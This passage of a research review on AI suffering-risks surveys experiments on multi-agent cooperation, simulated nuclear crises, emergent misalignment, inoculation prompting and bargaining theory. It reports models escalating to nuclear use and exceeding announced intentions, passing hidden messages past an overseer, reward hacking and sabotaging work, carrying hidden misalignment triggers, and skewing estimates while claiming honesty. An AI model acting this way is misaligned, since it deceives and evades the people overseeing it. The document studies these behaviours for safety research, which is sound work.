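In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) made the game harder. Each of the five agents now needed 7 fish per round, and an agent that ran out of food and savings was permanently out of the game. In some runs, agents could write laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and vote on them. A law might limit catches, share out savings or exile a member. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, whether or not it exiled anyone.

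| Fishery | Without lawmaking | With lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant (50 fish a round sustainable, 35 needed) | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight (average supply just equals need) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small (sustainable catch falls to 28, 35 needed) | 0.0% | 2.5% |

So 2026 models still often ruin a lake that could feed them all. The figures are not directly comparable with the 54% from 2024, because agents in the original game could not starve. The benefit of lawmaking in the abundant fishery is also uncertain. Its p-value was 0.21 after correction for multiple comparisons, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

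The smallest fishery could not feed five agents from the catch alone. The agents often proposed removing someone but rarely agreed to it. Across all three fisheries, they passed only 1.6% of the exile laws whose preview named a victim. Letting the models reason at length raised the success rate in the smallest fishery to 27.5%, and every successful group had removed members. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start also raised it to 27.5%, but nearly all of those groups kept all five members, a difference that the success rate alone does not show.

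Rehm then kept an exile law the same but changed how it was presented to voters. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named someone who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. In a related test, one sentence of framing could raise agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Support that depends this heavily on one sentence would not count as a goal by Taylor's standard, and is closer to prompt-following than to a stable propensity.

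The game is also a poor guide to other settings, since success in the abundant fishery did not carry over even to a smaller lake. It is even less like an s-risk, because agents cannot threaten to hurt a third party, and the worst they can do is take too many fish or vote to exile a neighbour. Its most useful lesson may be that spare resources can remove the need for a harsh choice, which better reasoning did not do.

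### Negotiating with unfamiliar partners

Bargaining requires an agent to judge what others will accept, as well as restrain itself. Taylor suggests measuring this with Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy that tests whether language models can find and coordinate on solutions that benefit everyone. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that earlier language models negotiated impressively in ordinary Diplomacy but also showed a troubling tendency to deceive. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which repeated play and self-criticism made language models more aggressive bargainers in a simple negotiation game.

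In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to look for more stable differences between models. In each round, a player scores higher by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both players score higher if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who betrayed it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents, which greatly reduced their scores. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. These patterns look like propensities, but a repeated choice between two moves is a very simple kind of negotiation.

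An agent may also learn to cooperate only with the kinds of partner it has met before. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent trained with partners who all bargain in similar ways may become catastrophically overconfident when it meets a different one. The Concordia contest addresses this problem. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) evaluated agents in situations where their interests partly overlapped and partly clashed. Such contests measure whether an agent's ability generalises, which is a better target than a high score in one game because the conflicts that worry s-risk researchers will not resemble any particular game. But these contests measure only ability, and an agent that can reach a fair deal with an unfamiliar partner may still choose to exploit that partner.

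### Simulated nuclear crises

Military simulations more closely resemble the conflicts that could lead to an s-risk, because agents in them can make threats and carry them out. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight invented nations. All five models escalated to some degree, even from neutral starting conditions. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear war. Escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

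In a more elaborate test, Payne had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played one of these games against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The percentages below are shares of each model's games.

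| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened when the simulation replaced its choice with a more extreme one, which the simulation sometimes did to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

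Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action. This matters for s-risks because the standard scenario begins with an agent making a threat it expects to work. If targets usually refuse, an agent that makes terrible threats will often have to either back down or carry them out.

The games also roughly test whether behaviour in one setting predicts behaviour in another. Payne sees strong parallels with the prisoner's dilemma results, and GPT-5.2 was indeed restrained in games without a deadline, losing all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Testing it only without a deadline would therefore have given a very misleading picture of how it behaves with one. But Payne did not vary the deadline within a single scenario, so other differences between the scenarios may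 explain part of the change.

It is hard to say how far this behavior reflects the models' own propensities. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some told a player that "this opportunity may not come again". Claude cited that line when it explained why it had to press its advantage. The games also had winners and losers, which rewards aggression. The results are good evidence that models can play a ruthless leader, but weaker evidence that they would behave ruthlessly without such a role.

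A much larger study found less extreme behaviour. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one course of action in each of 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording, ran every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

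Part of the gap comes from how the two studies count. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games with 30 decisions would contain at least one strike. That is far below 95%, so the roles, the deadlines and the opponents' reactions probably account for much of the rest.

The 2024 finding that language models escalate still holds, but by 2026 the differences between models and situations look at least as important. Seven of the eight models in Jensen and colleagues' study were most willing to choose nuclear options when advising North Korea, and more urgent wording made three of them more willing. The older finding that models are unpredictable has also held up. Models answered each escalation prompt five times, with only the order of the options changed, and all five answers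 agreed for only 43% of the prompts. Random choices among five options would agree far less often, so the models do have tendencies, but these are not dependable. Averages can also hide the answers that matter most, because a system that is usually cautious is still unsafe if it recommends a nuclear strike once in fifty crises.

Even a real nuclear war would fall well short of an s-risk. The simulations involve threats, refusals and retaliation, but they leave out much of what might make conflict between advanced AI systems different. The models could not inspect each other's code, make irrevocable commitments or threaten to create suffering minds. They were also playing human leaders of fictional states, and may well have recognised the scenarios as fiction.

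### Whether better cooperation skills could backfire

If experiments like these help developers build AI systems that negotiate better, the same skills could make those systems more dangerous. Dafoe and colleagues raised this objection to their own field in 2020. Agents that cooperate well can do so at the expense of outsiders, as firms do when they fix prices. Research on cooperation may also improve agents' ability to deceive and coerce. And successful cooperation often depends on coercion, such as the punishment of cheats, so it may be impossible to develop cooperative skills without coercive ones.

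There is some evidence for each worry. Besides the German petrol stations, Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models tried to pass hidden messages to each other while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, which suggests that collusion becomes easier as models improve. In Payne's games, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at higher stakes it usually went further than it had said it would. A reputation for honesty is essential to cooperation, but in these games it also made deception more effective.

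The usual reply is that researchers can choose which skills to advance. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) supports cooperative AI only if it limits side effects on general capabilities. Taylor is more cautious and leaves open whether anyone can improve cooperative capabilities without improving escalatory ones.

The causes of bargaining failure suggest some candidates. In the example of private information, B made a low offer because a strong A could not prove its strength. A method for verifying such facts would let A show that it expects 60 from a fight, and B would then do better to offer slightly more than 60. Hammond and colleagues discuss a version in which an agent reveals a fact only if it is guaranteed that doing so will not leave it worse off. This gives the agents less reason to fight without requiring them to become more persuasive. It can still do harm, because an agent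 that can prove its strength can also prove that it can carry out a threat.

Developers could restrict which commitments AI agents can make, much as courts enforce contracts but not blackmailers' threats. Hammond and colleagues list human oversight and limits on commitment power among the possible remedies. Banning all commitments would go too far, since a commitment never to give in to extortion may protect an agent from it. Developers could also change the training data or process to reduce vengefulness and the habit of seeing every interaction as a contest. This seems less likely to backfire than teaching agents to predict and influence each other, since those skills are as useful for fixing prices and finding the threat a rival fears most as they are for making peace.

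In practice, harmful collusion will often be hard to tell from beneficial cooperation, and *Institutional AI* (2026) lists this difficulty among the open problems in preventing collusion. Researchers can still test a proposed skill before promoting it, by training agents in it and then measuring how well they reach fair agreements, fix prices and extort concessions. If the training makes them much better at agreement and hardly any better at collusion or extortion, the case for selective progress is strong for that skill. If all three improve together, the objection still applies to that skill.

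## What experiments on malicious dispositions have found

AI agents that bargain well could still cause an s-risk if one of them wanted others to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes how the charity has changed its approach in response. It previously focused on measuring dangerous properties, mainly in relation to conflict. It now studies how these properties arise and how to steer them, and also considers motives for creating suffering that are unrelated to conflict.

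The charity concentrates on malice because some misaligned AI systems would be much worse than others. A system that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone for the materials, but unlike a sadistic system, it would gain nothing by keeping its victims alive in pain. The charity thinks a sadistic system could produce an outcome significantly worse than the destruction of everything valuable, so if alignment fails, it would prefer indifferent AI systems to malicious ones. An indifferent system could still cause suffering as a side effect or threaten to cause it to get its way, but it would lack the most direct reason to create suffering.

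### The persona hypothesis

Before it becomes a chatbot, a language model learns to predict text from scientists, salesmen, internet trolls and fictional villains. Some traits tend to occur together in this text. A character who sells contaminated medicine probably also lies and despises his customers, so a model predicts such stories better if it has learned that these go together. A bundle of correlated traits like this is called a model persona. Later training favours one persona, the helpful assistant. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards this persona as roughly a recombination of personas the model already had.

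If developers then fine-tune the model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, the easiest way to fit the new examples may be to strengthen a whole persona that behaves that way. The model would then start to show the persona's other traits, which nobody trained.

Leading models mostly behave well even when they get unusual prompts. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* treats the reason as an open question. One hypothesis is that the models have adopted the persona of a helpful assistant. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this hypothesis to fit models trained to follow instructions better than models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This limitation is important because developers rely heavily on that kind of reinforcement learning for their most capable models.

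### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known experiment, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for Python code with code that had security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

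Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and apparently neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. This suggested that the change depended on the apparent intention to harm an unsuspecting user. The effect also differs from a jailbreak, which tricks a model into dropping its safeguards. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that emergently misaligned models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

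Insecure code is only one of many causes of emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports stronger effects from training GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

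Fine-tuning on less harmful data can also make models broadly misaligned. In 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues found this in some of the models they fine-tuned on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of mostly harmless examples of reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In a typical example, the user asks for a glossary and says that more terms will earn a better score, which invites the model to pad the list.

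Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced the effect without any misbehaviour in the data by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of solos on an out-of-tune recorder. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. They suggest that the model somehow associates unpopular answers with malice. This fits the persona hypothesis better than the idea that the model has learned that harm is acceptable.

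All of these experiments trained models on written examples, so the models might have been copying the character of whoever wrote them. Wang and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. A grader gave higher scores to wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, but the model still became misaligned, and a version without safety training became more so. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy persona".

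In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the effect in a more realistic setting. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat and also became more likely to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users.

Other attempts have had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Some open models have also learned to cheat habitually without becoming malicious in other settings. Reinforcement learning can therefore cause emergent misalignment, but does not always do so.

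### Looking for personas inside the model

If the persona hypothesis is right, researchers should be able to find personas in a model's activations. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning to see which features had become more active. Then they strengthened or weakened individual features as the model answered, a technique called steering.

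"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" identified the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

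The toxic persona also became noticeably more active before the model's answers showed any misalignment, when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Misaligned answers appeared once a quarter of the examples were bad for health advice, and once three quarters were bad for code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar work on four open models. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then looked for the text most closely related to these features in a million web documents from a collection used to train language models, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

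This is good evidence that the material for a malicious persona exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives more direct evidence, because its experiments identified the relevant part of the activations before producing any misaligned model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied across questions, and that the original model's activations on a question helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it.

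A rival explanation is that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, instead of moving the assistant towards a particular bad one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test: fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep its characters distinct. If the assistant still becomes malicious, the damage is not necessary for the effect. This matters for s-risks because an incoherent model is less likely to pursue cruelty consistently than one with a stable, cruel character.

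### Inoculation prompting

Developers can't always remove bad examples from their training data, and they may not notice every reward hack. Tan and colleagues, several of them at the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposed that developers add an instruction to the training examples before fine-tuning that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Developers then leave the instruction out when they test or release the model.

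Telling a model to be evil during training can make it better behaved afterwards, because training changes a model most when the model gives the training examples a low probability. Suppose a model would give a certain harmful answer with probability 0.01, and the instruction raises this to 0.9. The usual measure of training error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. The instruction leaves far less error for training to correct, so there is less pressure to make the model malicious in general.

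Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a harmless problem. They trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. When they tested the model on new questions without the instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals.

The "malicious, evil assistant" instruction almost eliminated emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that misalignment fell by 75–90% in Anthropic's production training.

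Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed the method at about the same time. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a member of that project describes a change of mind about why the method works. The original theory was that a model does not learn to disobey if it cheats because its instructions allow cheating. The newer view is that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the examples in the training data, so training does not strengthen a cheating persona.

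Inoculation prompting doesn't necessarily teach the right behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* studied models that agree with users' false claims about maths, and found that inoculation rarely led them to give the correct answer. Similarly, a model that no longer takes revenge might still not respond sensibly to someone who cheats.

### Misalignment that training hides

A model that passes the usual tests may still be misaligned in situations that resemble its harmful training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this even after applying several supposed remedies. In one experiment, they trained models on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models behaved well until they were instructed to format their answers as Python strings.

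| Training | Cue added to the test | Misaligned answers without cue | Misaligned answers with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Python format | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Python format | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of a class | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | "Fishing trip" instead of "road trip" (one question) | 0% | 8.7% |

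The result in the third row revises one of the original experiment's conclusions. Giving a good reason for requesting insecure code had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 it partly hid the misalignment. GPT-4o showed very little of this effect.

Inoculation can leave similar triggers. In one test, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without inoculation, models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the formatting from those 90 examples. Inoculation greatly reduced that rate, but adding the inoculation prompt at test time raised it to almost 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona in some models.

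Retraining also seems to remove misalignment less completely than it first appeared to. Wang and colleagues found that retraining on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all misaligned answers from a model corrupted by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues retrained on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, and the Python cue still produced misaligned answers about ten times as often as ordinary prompts did, though the rate was only 0.41%. That rate may be tolerable in a chatbot, but even a rare trigger could cause serious harm in a system with great power.

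Riché and Warncke also warn, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, that researchers could mistake a different effect for successful inoculation. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model may learn to behave in the trained way only after that sentence. Removing the sentence would then weaken any trained trait, good or bad. In some of their seven replications, even irrelevant prompts weakened some of the traits, though in one, such prompts made the trained traits spread more widely.

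They tried to correct for this by using thousands of different wordings of the inoculation prompt. This often restored the good trait, but usually also brought back some of the bad trait. They concluded that the confound explains part of the benefit in at least some cases, but could not determine how much. Most of their results come from single training runs on fairly weak models.

The confound probably doesn't explain all of inoculation's effect. In the experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter models, inoculation reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. Still, the claims have become more modest. The subtitle of *Inoculation Prompting* originally said the method can "suppress" traits, and the later conference version says it can "reduce" their expression.

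### Inoculation without a prompt

A prompt cannot inoculate a model against a trait that the prompt fails to bring out. Many models refuse to produce hate speech even when instructed to, and they might also refuse to act sadistically. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, therefore replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. The method has three steps:

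1. Train the first adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it and attach it to the model, then train a second adapter on data that contains both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Discard the first adapter and release the model with the second.

The first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. In one test, the training data was French text in a cipher that the model had not learned, so no prompt could make the model use it. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting did not prevent it from learning the cipher.

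Across nine setups and five model families, the adapters gave the best observed trade-offs on average between keeping good traits and suppressing bad ones, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how large the improvement was. The basic version left fewer and weaker hidden triggers than prompting did, but retained less of the wanted trait. A developer could in principle use it against sadism, but would have to build an adapter for sadism first and keep that adapter secure.

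### Whether competition produces spite

These experiments mostly start with harmful or odd examples. S-risk researchers also want to know whether ordinary competitive training could produce spite without them. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes several ways this might happen. Training may select agents for finishing ahead of their rivals. It may also reward spite if opponents give in to an agent they believe will accept large losses in a fight. A model may imitate people who retaliate when it does them no good, or negotiators who wrongly assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Spite may also arise because training generalises in an unexpected way.

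Few people have a general wish to harm others, but a wish to punish wrongdoers is very common. According to a review that the charity cites, people taking revenge often do not seem to consider whether it will deter anyone. A model trained on human writing may therefore be more likely to become vengeful than to become spiteful towards everyone.

Constant-sum games seem an obvious place to look for spite. In these games the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, as when two agents divide 10 units between them. If an agent receives x, its opponent receives 10 − x. A spiteful agent that subtracts s times the opponent's payoff from its own values this outcome at

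x − s(10 − x) = (1 + s)x − 10s.

For any s above −1, this increases with x, so a spiteful agent and a selfish one prefer the same splits. Both prefer a 7–3 split in their own favour to a 6–4 split, for example. The rewards therefore cannot favour one motive over the other, and whether the agent learns "get more" or "leave them with less" depends on which rule is easier for it to learn.

The difference appears only in other games, such as the earlier choice between (5, 5) and (4, 0), where only a spiteful agent gives up 1 unit to deprive the other player of 5. A natural test is to train models on constant-sum games and then give them choices like this one.

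The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games generalises to spite, with grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute. It had not published the results when it reviewed its work in late 2025, and none of the five publications listed in its summer 2026 update is about these games. The Center also said that it had narrowed its focus to malevolent personas and would soon share an updated agenda. No one else seems to have published an answer either. Even a negative result would be useful, because it would make a threat model that the field takes seriously less likely.

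The closest published result is in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, where Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's score in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray the opponent, and it also became more selfish in other tests, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. So training on one game can change how a model treats others outside that game. But the model moved towards selfishness, or an s near zero, and a selfish agent has no reason to give up any of its own payoff to hurt others.

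If competitive training produces spite, developers could reward models for their absolute scores or replace some constant-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. However, rivals might offer worse deals to an aligned AI system they know is less spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful a system is. It considers reducing spite only "moderately more likely" to be beneficial than harmful, so someone who accepts the unawareness argument could still reject the work.

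### Telling a preference from a performance

None of these experiments shows that a model has a disposition to cause suffering for its own sake. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so advice to rob a bank counts even though people rob banks for money. Steering with the toxic persona produced answers in the style of a "comically evil" character, which looks a lot like role-play. The sabotage in Anthropic's experiments is more worrying because the model took harmful actions instead of only giving harmful answers, but a model might sabotage work to get a reward or avoid detection.

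*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares narrow fine-tuning with human antisocial behaviour. The dark triad is narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. These traits often accompany sadism in people, but it is unclear whether they do in language models.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used a better way to detect preferences. They asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said that, under a bet, they would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a certain number, and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version reversed the rule. An unbiased model would give the same estimate in both versions, but most models' estimates favoured the good cause. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause, Claude Opus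 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly claiming to be honest.

The preferences in this study were mostly benign or self-serving. For example, Claude models rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI. Betley and colleagues do not claim that models pursue these values in other contexts. But the method is useful for studying malice because the user asks for accuracy and does not invite the model to play a character.

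Researchers could adapt the test to sadism. In one version, a high estimate would cause a laboratory to use a painful procedure on mice instead of an equally effective painless one. A second version would reverse the rule. If a model's average estimate were 36 million when high estimates lead to pain and 30 million when low ones do, its estimates would be skewed towards causing pain. Further versions of the test could help to show why.

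| Change to the test | Model with a sadistic preference | Model playing a villain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every hint of fiction or villainy | still leans towards pain | stops |
| Tell the model to answer as a kind vet | still leans towards pain | stops |
| Replace the mice with robots that cannot feel | stops | may continue if destruction suits the role |

The researchers should also make the painful procedure worse for the user's project. A model has no obvious stake in a payoff of 4 or 5 units, but it does have a task, and a willingness to do that task badly to cause pain would be much stronger evidence of a sadistic disposition than an evil remark. The researchers would need to repeat the test with cues from the training data, since the disposition might not appear without them, and to allow for models that recognise the test and behave well.

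The second column describes an ideal case. A real model might play a villain so persistently that it favoured pain in the first two versions as well. In a powerful system, this would be about as dangerous as a genuine preference. To find out where such a disposition came from, researchers could give the same tests to copies of one model trained separately on constant-sum games, cooperative games and insecure code.

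## Progress in theory: bargaining that makes conflict less costly

Even AI systems without malice could go to war if they commit to incompatible demands. Some s-risk researchers assume that bargaining will sometimes fail and look for ways to make the failure less harmful. Most of this work consists of definitions and proofs about agents that nobody has built, so there is no failure rate to track. Its progress has to be judged by what researchers can newly prove and how closely the proofs fit agents that might really exist.

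### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) asked how people who delegate a game to representatives could achieve one without predicting how the representatives will play. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

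In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or send only the country's leader. Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so by default both commissions will raise one. If both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

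The parliaments can do better by changing both commissions' instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and each must treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions now face the same dilemma as before, so they should make the same demands. Demands that would have led to war now lead only to a disagreement between two unarmed leaders in the desert. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country adopts them too, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed rival.

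In symbols, let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the representatives play under the new instructions. Π(Γ) is the outcome they reach in Γ, and u gives the payoffs by the original players' values. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, for every player and with certainty,

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)).

The proof for the desert example does not require anyone to know Π(Γ). It assumes only that the representatives ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more plausible for an ideal strategist than for a language model, whose answers can change with the wording of a question.

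### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an example that runs roughly as follows:

1. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. Alice could threaten to spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market.
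2. Before she makes any threat, Bob gives his agent an extra goal, which is to prevent Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent cares about this as much as it cares about the adverts, or slightly more.
3. Alice confirms that the agent really has this goal. Threatening to burn money now works at least as well as threatening to run adverts, so she can do that instead.
4. The agent gives in as often as it would have done before. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

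If Bob's agent cares equally about the harm originally threatened and the burnt money, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so some versions make the agent care slightly more about the burnt money. Alice still has a chance of getting what she wants, so she has less reason to resist this arrangement than a commitment by Bob's agent never to give in. In an s-risk scenario, the hope is that an extortionist would threaten to waste its own resources instead of threatening to create suffering minds.

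With simulated conflict, agents bargain as they otherwise would but agree in advance on what happens if they fail. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes agents that commit to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Each side makes the demands it would have made if a real war were the only alternative to agreement.
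2. If the demands are compatible, the two sides make a deal and no simulation is necessary.
3. If not, they simulate the war and divide the resources as its result dictates.

Two parties who would have fought over a territory can also settle the dispute by lottery, with each party's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. For s-risks, a lottery may even be safer than simulating the war, because a very detailed simulation might contain minds that suffer.

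### When the prospect of a milder conflict raises demands

Suppose an agreement gives each side 50, a real war gives each 10, and a simulated war whose result both sides honour gives each 40. If bargaining fails 10% of the time, each side expects 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 without the SPI and 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49 with it.

But because a milder conflict is less frightening, both sides may demand more, much as insured people may take more risks. If bargaining then fails half the time, each side expects 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 45, which is less than it expected without the SPI. In general, each side expects 50 − 10c with the SPI, where c is the chance of conflict, so the SPI leaves both sides worse off if c exceeds 40%.

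An agent therefore has reason to ask how its rival sets its demands before it joins an SPI. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that it might impose:

- **Participation independence** means that an agent's demands are the same as if its counterpart had not joined the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence** means that an agent's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not join.

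An agent can meet the condition on participation without meeting the one on foreknowledge. For instance, it might demand 60% of the resources whether or not the other side joins, but only because it expected the other side to join. If it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join, it would have demanded 50%.

The table shows one side's expected payoff under three ways of setting demands. Higher demands raise the chance of conflict from 10% to 50%. If either side refuses the SPI, any conflict is a real war.

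| How both sides set their demands | Joins the SPI | Refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand more only if the other side joins (neither condition holds) | 45 | 46 |
| Demand more in the expectation that the other side will join, and do not back down if it refuses (participation independence only) | 45 | 30 |
| Make the same demands as without the SPI (both conditions hold) | 49 | 46 |

In the top row, each side does better by refusing, so neither uses the SPI. In the middle row, joining is clearly better than refusing, so both sides join. This is more troubling, because each would have expected 46 if nobody had thought of the SPI. In this example, participation independence gives agents a reason to join, but only foreknowledge independence ensures that they gain from the SPI's existence.

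DiGiovanni is less sure that foreknowledge independence is necessary than this example suggests, and lists the question as a research priority. The answer matters in practice because a developer could satisfy participation independence with a suitable commitment at the time of bargaining, whereas foreknowledge independence may also constrain decisions that people make years earlier, when they already expect to use an SPI.

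### What researchers have proved

An SPI leaves everyone better off if everyone uses it, but an individual agent might still prefer not to use it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when agents would choose to use one. Each agent tries to maximise its own expected payoff, given its beliefs about the other. It does this by submitting a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing an action.

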